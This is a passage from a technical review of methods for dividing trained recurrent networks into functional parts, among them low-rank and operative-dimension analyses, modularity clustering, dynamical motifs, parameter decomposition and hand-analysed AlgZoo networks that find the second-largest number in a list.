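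A matrix with 15 operative dimensions makes the network low-rank, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's theory of low-rank networks becomes relevant to networks trained without restrictions. But the dimensions are additive components, so they do not split the network into 15 independent parts.

### Dimensions for different inputs

Sampling states from only some of the conditions gives dimensions for a particular function. Krause and colleagues calculated one set of dimensions from states in the first context and another from states in the second. The two sets were only weakly aligned. A network rebuilt from the first set did well in the first context and poorly in the second, and a network rebuilt from the second set did the reverse.

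They then divided the same states by the network's answer, positive or negative, instead of by context. These two sets were much more closely aligned, and a network rebuilt from either set worked comparatively well for both answers. The trained networks therefore used different parts of the weight matrix to process the two signals, but largely the same parts to reach either answer. This division of the weight matrix was not visible in the weights themselves or in the contributions of individual units.

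Of the results on dense networks so far, this one comes closest to a usable split. An analyst who wants to understand the network's behaviour in one context can study a smaller network that reproduces it. But each trial has only one context, so the two parts never have to work at the same time. The experiment therefore does not show whether parts that are active together could also be separated.

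### A navigation task that needs weak components

Krause and colleagues tested their reduced networks under the same input conditions as in training, changing only the noise. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) also tested inputs with different statistics from those used in training. Their task was path integration, or tracking one's location by adding up one's movements.

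An agent controlled by a recurrent network moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step, the network outputs "stop" or "go". After "go", the agent advances by a random amount, which the network receives as its speed input. On half the trials, a cue shows when the agent is in the reward zone. On the other half, the network has to estimate the agent's location from the speeds alone.

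Hawes and Nolan trained 162 models by reinforcement learning, with three random starts for each of 54 designs, and kept those that earned over 95 per cent of the available reward. They report detailed results for a representative agent with 512 ReLU units. The two largest singular values in its recurrent matrix were clearly larger than the rest. Activity along the corresponding directions closely followed the agent's location. It carried almost no information about speed, and many of the weaker components carried more.

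At the speeds used in training, the five largest components were enough to earn over 75 per cent of the reward, and the agent usually made its first stop in the right place on trials without a cue. However, it made many unnecessary stops after the reward zone. Earning over 99 per cent of the reward took at least 224 components.

The weaker components mattered more when the speeds changed. The full network handled half and twice the training speeds. At half speed, a version with 128 components earned no reward on trials without a cue, because it either overshot the reward zone or never stopped. At double speed, low-rank versions tended to stop too early, and matching the full network's accuracy took more than 128 components. Low-rank versions still did well on trials with a cue, so their errors came from tracking location rather than from stopping.

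A simple estimator makes the same kinds of error. Suppose that the average speed in training is 3 and that the estimator adds 1.3v − 0.9 to its position estimate at each step when the true speed is v. At a speed of 3 it adds exactly 3, and its errors at higher and lower speeds tend to cancel during training, so it can do fairly well at the trained speeds but still fail badly at others. At a constant speed of 1.5, it adds only 1.05 per step, so it places the agent at position 95 when the true position is about 136. At a constant speed of 6, it adds 6.9 per step and places the agent at 95 when the true position is about 83.

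### How the correction works

To find out what the weaker components contribute, Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for a single step and followed the activity along the two leading directions. Even the full network at first overestimated or underestimated the agent's progress, depending on where the agent was on the track. On the next step, the activity returned to the correct value.

They then repeated the test but reduced the matrix to its two largest components just before the correction. The activity did not return to the correct value. Restoring two more reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224 components.

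Hawes and Nolan also rewrote the recurrent matrix in the basis of its left singular vectors, the directions in which its components send their output. Each entry of the new matrix describes how strongly activity along one direction affects activity along another at the next step. They set chosen entries to zero, converted the matrix back to the original units and ran the agent at half speed. This is a more specific test than truncation because it removes one component's influence on another without deleting either.

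Removing the effect of either leading direction on itself reduced the reward to zero on trials without a cue. Removing the effects of the weaker directions on either leading one also quickly reduced this reward to zero, although each effect was small. By contrast, removing the inputs to any of the weaker directions tested left the reward above 99 per cent.

An analyst therefore cannot predict how the two leading components behave in the full network by studying them alone. They represent the agent's location, but the accuracy of that representation depends on signals from many other components. Hawes and Nolan call the leading components a core and the rest a scaffold, names that describe their different functions.

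A two-dimensional version of the task gave similar results. The agent moved through a maze in eight possible directions, and a context cue determined which of five zones held the reward. With 64 components, the agent earned the maximum reward with and without a cue, so the remaining components would have seemed unnecessary if judged by reward alone. But the network's activity still indicated the agent's location poorly, and the agent took much less efficient routes. After a change in speed, errors along the leading direction stayed below 0.2 in the full network but exceeded 1.0 in a rank-two version.

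### Fifteen directions of activity

Another experiment by Hawes and Nolan complicates the conclusion that the agent needs a high-rank matrix. They calculated the principal components of the network's activity, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. At every step, they kept the activity along the first few directions and held the activity along the others at its average values. The altered activity then fed into the output layers and the next recurrent step.

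At the trained speeds, 15 directions were enough for over 99 per cent of the reward. This manipulation is equivalent to changing the recurrent matrix. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the 15 directions, and let m be the average activity. The experiment replaces the state h with m + VVᵀ(h − m), so the recurrent input becomes

WVVᵀh + W(m − VVᵀm)

The first term is an ordinary recurrent input with the matrix WVVᵀ, whose rank is at most 15. The second is constant and acts as a bias. The agent therefore earned almost all the reward with effectively a rank-15 recurrent matrix, although it needed at least 224 components when Hawes and Nolan added them in order of singular value.

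These results are compatible because many small components can carry one simple signal. Suppose 200 weak components each add 0.01 times the same speed signal to the location estimate. Together they add a correction of twice that signal. Deleting half of them halves the correction, so it seems to be spread over 200 components. But in different coordinates, a single component of the same matrix can carry the whole signal.

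At new speeds, the agent needed more than 35 directions of activity to earn over 99 per cent of the reward. This is a lower limit, so it does not establish how large the necessary matrix is, but it shows that some directions are needed only at certain speeds. The third principal component, which mainly represents speed, mattered only when the speeds differed from those in training.

Variance is also an unreliable guide to importance. The sixth principal component explained 4.1 per cent of the variance in activity, but holding it at its average reduced performance without a cue by 93 per cent. A ranking based on effects, like that of Krause and colleagues, might therefore need fewer directions than one based on variance.

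### Small core or distributed computation?

Both studies found that when components are added in order of singular value, many must be kept before performance recovers. Only Krause and colleagues ranked the weight components by their effect on the dynamics, and only Hawes and Nolan tested inputs with new statistics. The table shows how much the evidence overlaps.

| | Krause and colleagues | Hawes and Nolan |
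|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 tanh units | 512 ReLU units |
| Standard for success | At most 4 times the original error | Over 99% of the reward |
| Singular-value components needed | 88 and 86 | At least 224 |
| Smaller set sufficient for trained inputs | 15 or 29 operative column dimensions | 15 directions of activity |
| Requirement for new inputs | Not tested | More than 128 singular-value components, or more than 35 directions of activity |

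Evidence from a different method also suggests that some abilities need a higher rank. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026) trained networks to chase a moving target. Each network received both starting positions and then only the target's velocity. To measure anticipation, they checked how closely the network's path followed a straight line to the target's final position, and compared the result with that of a model that always headed for the target's current position.

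Networks with restricted rank still caught the target accurately, but they anticipated its movements only if the rank was high enough. All the networks represented the target's position relative to the pursuer, but only the higher-rank ones also represented both positions within the arena. Because the restriction applied throughout training, each network's directions were learned under it, and the result does not depend on the order in which an analyst removes components. However, a low-rank network might fail to learn anticipation even if suitable low-rank weights exist.

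Training under a restriction can also produce a different solution from the one an unrestricted network learns. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) describes networks whose recurrent matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, with some entries set to zero. Such designs fix the structure in advance, but they can't show whether an existing dense network has it. Setting entries to zero can also raise the rank. For example, a matrix filled with ones has rank one, but keeping only its diagonal gives the identity matrix, which has full rank.

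Applying operative dimensions to Hawes and Nolan's agent would settle whether it has a small functional core that ranking by singular value had hidden. An analyst would calculate the dimensions from states visited at the trained speeds, rebuild the recurrent matrix from increasing numbers of them, and test each version at half and double speed. The agent would have such a core if a few dozen dimensions restored the full network's accuracy.

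Failure would not prove that the computation is distributed, because states visited at the trained speeds may not reveal the directions needed at other speeds. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with states from several speeds and hold out other speeds for testing. If a small set then worked at the held-out speeds, the core would be small but visible only under varied inputs. If accuracy still required hundreds of dimensions, the evidence for a distributed computation would be much stronger. Running the test on all the successfully trained models would show whether the answer depends on the choice of representative agent.

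A small core would need a further test before it counted as a set of separate parts. An analyst could use Hawes and Nolan's method of cutting influences between directions to stop the operative dimensions that represent location from affecting those that correct it. If the correction signals stayed the same, the core would be close to a cascade, and the analyst could study the correction first. If they changed, the two sets of dimensions would form a loop, and the analyst would have to study them together.

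## Finding groups of neurons and sparse weight components in trained networks

Operative dimensions are directions that usually involve all of a network's units. Other methods search trained networks for parts with clearer boundaries, such as groups of units that are active together, or for weight components that matter only for some inputs. Researchers can test such a part by ablating it to see which abilities depend on it, or by ablating everything else to see what it can do alone. The results can differ. For example, ten tasks may all depend on a shared memory that cannot perform any of them alone.

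### Grouping units by their activity

Modularity maximisation divides units into groups whose members are more strongly correlated than chance would predict. It rates each possible division with a version of the modularity score Q that uses correlations instead of connections:

Q = Σ_ij (A_ij − P_ij) δ(g_i, g_j)

Here A_ij is the correlation between the activity of units i and j, and P_ij is the value expected by chance. The factor δ is 1 if the two units have the same group label g and 0 if not, so only pairs within a group count. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, every other pair has a correlation of 0.1, and the value expected by chance is 0.3 for all pairs. Counting each pair once, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} each contribute 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, for a score of 1. Merging them adds four pairs at −0.2 each, which lowers the score to 0.2. A search algorithm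 looks for the division with the highest score.

*Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to networks that had to report which of two noisy signals had the higher mean. In one network, the method found four groups. The average activity of two groups rose with accumulated evidence, one for the first signal and the other for the second. The other two groups followed the cue for when to answer. Tanner and colleagues then cut the connections from one evidence group to the output units. Accuracy collapsed on trials where that group's signal was the right answer and stayed high on the rest.

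Because this ablation leaves the recurrent connections intact, it shows that the output layer reads the two answers from different units, but not that either group could accumulate evidence without the other. Tanner and colleagues also report that lesions to different groups change the network's dynamics in different ways, but this would be true whether or not the groups interact.

They then found that, in small feedforward networks with random inputs, the group boundaries followed the signs of each unit's incoming weights. With two inputs, there are four combinations of signs and so four groups. This rule is only approximate. For linear units with independent inputs of equal variance, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Units with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) differ in the sign of their second weight but have a correlation of 0.98,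 while units with weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have matching signs but a correlation of only 0.20. The angles vary continuously, but modularity maximisation puts every unit in exactly one group, so a sharp boundary in its output may not correspond to a gap between the units.

In recurrent networks, similarity between units' rows in the recurrent matrix was a poor guide to which units were correlated. Similarity between their rows in the Jacobian, the table of slopes used in Newton's method, was a better one. Tanner and colleagues compared Jacobian similarity with activity correlation in 50 networks trained on the signal task. The average correlation between the two was 0.40 when they averaged the Jacobian along the paths that the activity took, and 0.13 when they used the Jacobian near the states where the activity settled. On a second task, the figures were 0.27 and 0.18.

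This improvement probably comes from a part of the update that is missing from the simple formula introduced at the beginning, such as each unit keeping a share of its old value. In that formula, each row of the Jacobian is the matching row of the recurrent matrix multiplied by one slope. The cosine ignores a row's length, so the weights and the Jacobian would give the same result.

The input weights also partly predicted the groups, and Tanner and colleagues found a similar relationship in brain-imaging data from mice and humans. Some groups may therefore reflect shared input rather than recurrent wiring, which is the common input problem again. The groups also changed with the task. In one network that had learned two tasks, the grouping of its units was enough to identify which one it was performing. The analyst therefore has to find the groups again when the task changes.

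### Clusters in networks trained on many tasks

If a network has learned many tasks, an analyst can check whether ablating a group of neurons impairs a sensible subset of them. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network on 20 related tasks, sorted its units into clusters, and silenced the clusters one at a time. Silencing a cluster impaired the tasks that shared some computation and left the others unaffected, but the reason was unclear. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on this experiment.

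Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it through a delay and then responds in the same direction (a "pro" task) or the opposite direction (an "anti" task). A separate input specifies the task. For each unit, they measured how much its activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task, and divided by the unit's highest value. They then clustered units with similar profiles. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another impaired anti tasks and hardly changed the activity in the corresponding pro tasks.

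To explain these effects, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. The inputs changed only between periods of a task, so the network had one set of fixed points within each period. During the delay, these included a ring of nearly stable states, each storing one direction. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into a position where it could affect the network's output. They call such a pattern of dynamics a dynamical motif.

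The same ring served several tasks. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one task to another and tracked the fixed points. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly all the way. Two categorisation tasks shared the fixed points that pushed the activity away from the category boundary. They found no such continuous link between a delayed anti task and an immediate pro task, but acknowledge that a different path between the two inputs might have revealed one. Limited capacity does not seem to explain the sharing, because much larger networks without noise also reused motifs.

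Motifs are useful for explanation, but they aren't independent parts. Each one starts from the state that the previous one produced, so an error in processing the stimulus carries over into memory. Several tasks reuse the same motif, so damage to it affects all of them. The same recurrent matrix produces different motifs under different inputs, so the motifs don't correspond to separate parts of the matrix. An analyst can still study a single task period in isolation by fixing the input and supplying the starting state.

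Whether motifs correspond to groups of units depends on the activation function. Networks whose units could not have negative activity had clear clusters. Tanh networks organised the tasks similarly, but the clusters did not line up with individual units. To see why, suppose two computations need perpendicular activity patterns, u and v, to avoid interfering, so that u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … = 0. If no entry is negative, every product must be zero, so no unit is active in both patterns. With tanh, entries can be negative, so perpendicular patterns can use the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Silencing one cluster of units at a time could then miss a division that silencing directions in activity space would reveal.

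The clusters also depend on a threshold, which Driscoll and colleagues note was arbitrary and sometimes merged different clusters in the ablation tests. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) evaluates a network of 256 spiking neurons on each task, once with a single cluster silenced and once with only that cluster active. A cluster's contribution to the same task could differ greatly between two types of input, so labelling it by task alone would have been misleading.

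Later work has found the same mixture of sharing and separation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) examines 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. Four tasks used largely overlapping directions of activity, although choosing among three options needed one more dimension than the others. The fifth task, which required memory because the options appeared one after another, used a nearly perpendicular set. Recordings from mice in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) suggest that brains also reuse parts. One set of directions in the prefrontal cortex held the memory of a stimulus during the first delay and the planned response during the second. Mice with more overlap between the two tended to perform better, but this correlation does not show that the overlap improved performance.

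Ablating a group of units also requires a control group, since removing any units may do damage. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) studies LSTMs that could navigate either by direction or by moving between known places. It selects the ten units most closely related to each type of action and, as a control, the ten that explain the least about either. This control is rather weak, because units that explain little about the actions may also have little effect on the network. Ten equally active units with no preference for either type of action would be a fairer comparison.

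### One module per output class

Networks can also be divided by which units they need for a particular answer, rather than by which units work together. In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) cut trained networks into one module per output class. In a network that labels parts of speech, for example, one module recognises verbs and another nouns. For translation, they made one module per target language rather than one per word. They wanted to let engineers reuse and replace parts of a network without retraining it.

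To build the verb module, they run the network on examples with and without the label "verb" and record each unit's average absolute activity, leaving out extreme values. Units that are less active for verbs than for other words are candidates for removal. The procedure removes those with the largest difference first, along with all their connections, and stops once it has removed 20 per cent. Beyond that point, the modules began to work badly. In an LSTM or GRU, a removed unit disappears from every gate. Finally, the procedure merges all the other labels in the output layer into one, so that the module answers only "verb" or "not verb". To label a word, all the modules process the same input and a vote decides between them. (For ReLU networks the rule is different. It removes units that are never active for the label but restores any that are active for other labels.)

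Imtiaz and colleagues handled the time steps in two ways. The "rolled" version pools the observations from all steps and produces one reduced set of weights. The "unrolled" version repeats the selection at each step and keeps a separate set of weights for each. Pooling can remove a unit that matters at only one step. Suppose a unit's average activity is 0.9 for verbs and 0.1 for other words at the first step, but 0.2 and 0.6 at each of the next nine. The pooled averages are 0.27 and 0.55, so the unit is a candidate for removal at every step, including the first, where it is much more active for verbs than for other words.

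The tests covered 60 networks, including plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, with one to four layers. The tasks were classifying mathematics questions and user requests, labelling toxic comments, tagging parts of speech, and translating English into French, German and Italian. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, when the modules replaced the original network. The score is accuracy for every task except translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

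| Output | One set of weights | Separate weights at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One label per input | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Several labels per input | −50.9 | −1.0 |
| Translation | +0.1 | −0.2 |

With one set of weights, part-of-speech tagging lost between 75 and 85 points in every network. Separate weights almost eliminated the loss. Translation didn't need them, probably because the target language stays the same throughout a sentence, while the correct part of speech changes from word to word. However, separate weights turn the module into a chain of different networks fitted to particular positions in the sequence, so it can no longer run for any number of steps as a recurrent network can.

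The modules also worked in new combinations. Pairs of modules from the same classification network were on average 0.6 points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the two classes. For pairs of translation modules, BLEU was 4.4 points higher. Combining modules from networks with different output formats lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Replacing a module in the weakest network with one from the strongest did not generally improve accuracy. The average change ranged from +0.1 to −2.7 points across the four classification datasets. Replacements between different formats lowered scores by 8.5 points on average.

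In a more practical test, Imtiaz and colleagues added Ukrainian to a translation system. A network trained on all the languages together reached a BLEU score of 32.1. Adding a module cut from another multilingual network gave 31.9, and adding a small network trained only on Ukrainian gave 32.5. The last result shows that separately trained networks combine well, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained network has separable parts.

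These modules count as separate parts only if they don't overlap too much. Imtiaz and colleagues compared the weights of each module with those of the original network using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets. The average was 0.82 for one set of weights and 0.83 for separate sets. These figures suggest that the modules are similar to the original, although Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that they differ significantly. If each module keeps 82 per cent of the original weights unchanged, any two modules share at least 64 per cent of the original weights, and ten modules together contain about eight times as many weights as the original network.

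The procedure makes this overlap likely, since it stops after removing a fifth of the units and keeps every unit that is equally active for all classes. A unit that detects the end of a sentence, for example, would stay in every module. Each module must also recognise examples that do not belong to its class, which requires much of the same processing. The ten modules are therefore more like lightly pruned copies of the network than separate parts of it. Comparing them with networks that have a random fifth of their units removed would show how much the choice of units matters.

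### Components that only some inputs need

Groups of units cannot describe two computations that use the same units in different directions. A sum of weight components can describe them, but the same weights can be split into many different sums. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria for choosing among them: the components must add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the output for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank. Without the simplicity criterion, the whole network would count as a single component used for every input.

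Singular-value components sum exactly to the original weight matrix and have rank one, but their definition doesn't ensure that each is needed for only some inputs. Parameter decomposition instead learns its components by gradient descent, using the network's behaviour on its training data.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components that were each a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, kept the components with the highest estimates, and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. It found the known mechanisms in three small artificial networks. But 100 components needed 100 times the memory of the network, and gradients can give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. The method also worked only if the analyst correctly guessed roughly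 how many components each input should use.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent detects one pattern v in its input and adds a multiple of one pattern u to its output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations that share directions. For every input, a small additional network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and trains the weakened network to give the original output. A subcomponent therefore stays intact if g = 1 and may shrink by any amount, even to zero, if g = 0. A penalty on g pushes it down wherever the network can still give the original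 output.

The random amounts matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would discard them. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so the stricter test classes both as important. It would also expose the nearly cancelling parts that a change of coordinates can produce in a linear network.

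But random ablation can miss errors that appear only when a particular combination of subcomponents is ablated. If 5,000 subcomponents each add 0.001 to an output and another 5,000 each subtract 0.001, shrinking each by a random amount typically shifts the output by about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel. Removing only those that add shifts it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore used gradients to search for the most damaging permitted ablations and trained the decomposition to withstand them. They also penalised subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, to make the method less likely to merge unrelated computations.

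They applied this adversarial version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 of these were important at each position in the text. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random ablations and to 2.94 when only the important subcomponents were kept. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the removed subcomponents still contained much of what it had learned.

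The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the search for damaging ablations, when the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but not 160 steps, when it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Even so, a subcomponent found to be unimportant is unimportant under typical ablations, not under every combination. The researchers also tested their understanding more directly by editing the weights by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended.

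Two other methods relax the original requirements. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, 2025) decompose gradients rather than weights. They look for a small number of directions in which changing the weights would move the network's output for an input towards a reference output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) tie each weight component to one recurring pattern in the network's activity and train the components to reproduce the output of a single matrix. They no longer require the components to add up to the weights or to withstand separate ablations.

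This made the method practical for individual matrices in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. To test the components of a matrix from a 2-billion-parameter model, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples that activated one component and one that activated another. It picked out the odd example 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for components from the adversarial method, which is no better than chance. The components are evidently easier to label, but a component can pass this test without being independently removable.

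### What changes when the same matrix acts at every step

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition can be applied to any architecture, but the published tests use feedforward networks and transformers, and none appears to use a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, the same matrix acts at every time step, so the analyst must decide whether to define a component's importance for a whole sequence or for a single step.

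The earlier quarter-turn matrix, with rows (0, −0.9) and (0.9, 0), shows why it matters whether we measure each step separately or the whole sequence together. The matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces. The first carries unit 1's value to unit 2, and the second carries unit 2's value back to unit 1 with its sign reversed. From the state (1, 0), the network goes to (0, 0.9) and then to (−0.81, 0). Only the first piece matters at the first step, because unit 2 is at zero, and only the second matters at the next step, because unit 1 is at zero. Each piece is therefore needed at half the steps, but both count as needed when we measure the whole sequence together.

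The choice also affects which pieces are grouped together. Stochastic parameter decomposition assumes that the analyst will later combine subcomponents that tend to be active at the same time. In this example, the two pieces form a single oscillation but are never active at the same time. Combining pieces needed for the same sequences would recover the oscillation, but it might also join unrelated computations that occur in those sequences, such as storing a stimulus and producing a response.

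Transformers raise part of this problem too, and the adversarial method already assigns importance separately at each position in a text. But a recurrent network feeds the result of each step back into the same matrix at the next step, which a transformer layer does not do between positions, so small ablations can accumulate. If a component preserves a memory and an ablation weakens it by 1 per cent at every step, only 37 per cent of the expected value remains after 100 steps. A test of one step would class that ablation as harmless. Training would therefore have to compare outputs after long runs, and a search for damaging ablations could add damage at every step.

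A component's importance can also depend on what happens later. Suppose a network stores two numbers, and a cue at the end determines which one it should output. The component that stores the first number matters only if the cue selects that number, but its activity at the time of storage is the same either way. The small networks in the stochastic method estimate a subcomponent's importance from its current activity alone, so they would give the same estimate in both cases. For a recurrent network, the estimate would need to use the whole sequence.

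One advantage of parameter decomposition over Imtiaz and colleagues' unrolled modules is that the description would not need new weights for each position. The components could stay the same while their importance varied from step to step. Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks would be good ones to try it on, because their clusters do not line up with units. If the components that store a direction were important in every task with the same kind of memory, and ablating them impaired only those tasks, the method would have found a shared motif in the weights. Like other additive components, however, these components would not run as separate networks.

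## Small trained networks taken apart by hand or by program

If a network is small enough, an analyst can read every recurrent weight and work out what each unit computes. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, provides recurrent networks and transformers for this purpose. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The Center's researchers also described how far they had got in explaining three of the recurrent networks.

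These three networks receive a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest. For the list 1, 3, 2, the answer is the third position. They use the simple update formula introduced at the beginning, with ReLU units and no bias. After the last number, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

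The largest of the three has 16 units and reads ten numbers. It has 432 parameters, made up of 16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 output weights. It answers correctly for 95.3 per cent of lists drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its recurrent matrix has no imposed zeros, so it is an ordinary dense network.

### Two neurons that track the maximum

The researchers first rescaled the neurons by positive factors, one of the few coordinate changes that pass through ReLU exactly. They then noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, the two neurons follow

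n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Here x is the new input, and the right-hand sides use the old values. Let s be the sum of the two old values. Neither value can be negative, so neuron 2 simply becomes s. Neuron 4 becomes the amount by which x exceeds s, or zero if x is smaller. The new sum is therefore s or x, whichever is larger. Since both neurons start at zero, their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. The inputs 1, 3 and 2 give these values:

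| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

Linear analysis would not reveal this memory. The pair's recurrent matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its square is zero. Both eigenvalues are therefore zero, and a linear network with these weights would lose every input within two steps. The memory comes from neuron 4 switching on and off. When it is off, its row drops out of the matrix, which then has an eigenvalue of 1 and preserves the sum. When it is on, the old maximum enters neuron 2 with a positive sign and neuron 4 with a negative one, so it cancels out of the sum and x replaces it.

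### Neurons 6, 7 and 1

Neurons 6 and 7 receive strong connections only from this pair. Their rounded updates are

n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

Neuron 7 measures the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, because the old value of neuron 2 does not yet include that number.

Neuron 1 takes input from all four:

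n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Let p be the previous input. The old value of neuron 7 is the maximum minus p, so n₂ + n₄ − n₇ equals p. With the number before p left out, the maximum exceeds p by the old value of neuron 6. Adding that value to p gives this maximum, so neuron 1 compares the latest input with the largest number, leaving out the one two places before the latest input.

After the inputs 1, 3 and 2, neurons 7 and 1 both equal 1, and neuron 6 equals 0. This means that some number exceeds the latest by 1, which remains true without the first number but not without the second. The second number must therefore be the largest and the third the second-largest, which is correct.

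These five neurons form a cascade rather than separate blocks. Neurons 2 and 4 influence neurons 6 and 7, and all four influence neuron 1, with almost no influence in the other direction. The rounded version of neurons 6 and 7 gets all its memory from neurons 2 and 4. Without those links, each would compute ReLU(−x), which depends only on the latest input. An analyst therefore has to start with neurons 2 and 4.

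### Where the explanation stops

Leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the new maximum, while leaving out any other number leaves the maximum unchanged. The Alignment Research Center used this to build by hand a network that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maxima and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. The zero in the formulas distorts the maxima only when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, as in about 1 per cent of lists. But the handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones.

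They explained five neurons. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, so the method of adding one or two neurons at a time to an almost isolated group no longer works. The approximations also become less accurate for more complex neurons. Any error in neuron 2's memory can build up from step to step, and it affects every neuron further down the cascade.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

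The Alignment Research Center wants an explanation of a network to make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running it on examples. This is a stricter standard than being able to describe what some neurons do. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the Center's aim as an algorithm that takes an explanation as input and produces this estimate, in contrast to research that seeks a partial, human understanding.

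The benchmark is random sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the correct answers. With 10,000 lists, this estimate would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points for the 432-parameter network. Each list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a competing method would have to be as accurate using no more than about 29 million. Because a single estimate might be close by luck, the researchers propose adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. Averaging over networks trained from different random starts would be better but would take more computation.

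This standard is better than the tests used for most of the methods so far at exposing a description that sounds convincing but leaves out whatever causes the network's mistakes. An estimate of 99 per cent accuracy for a network that scores 95.3 per cent would reveal the omission. The standard is also very demanding, because an analyst could correctly identify a separate part and still be unable to predict the accuracy of the whole network.

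The Alignment Research Center came much closer to meeting the standard for the two smaller networks:

| | 10 parameters | 32 parameters | 432 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers in each list | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy of handmade version | 100% | 99.99% | 99%, with 22 units |
| Estimate from the weights | Much more efficient than sampling | About as efficient as sampling | None as efficient as sampling |

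The handmade version of the smallest network shows how it works. Its two units follow

a ← ReLU(b − a + x)

b ← ReLU(a − b − x)

After the first number, a − b equals that number. After the second, a is positive if the second number is larger, and b is positive if the first is larger. The trained weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes. To measure the effect of these differences, the researchers divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and both coefficients are positive. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove the answer right. In the other two, perfect accuracy requires equal coefficients, and the trained ones agree to about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very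 close to the measured one. Estimating it that precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists.

They also used a test called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 adds 11. The total for the smallest network is about 40 bits. The researchers consider the network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits training used to select its weights, which they think is plausible here.

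Checking every region becomes impractical for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than they are about the smallest one.

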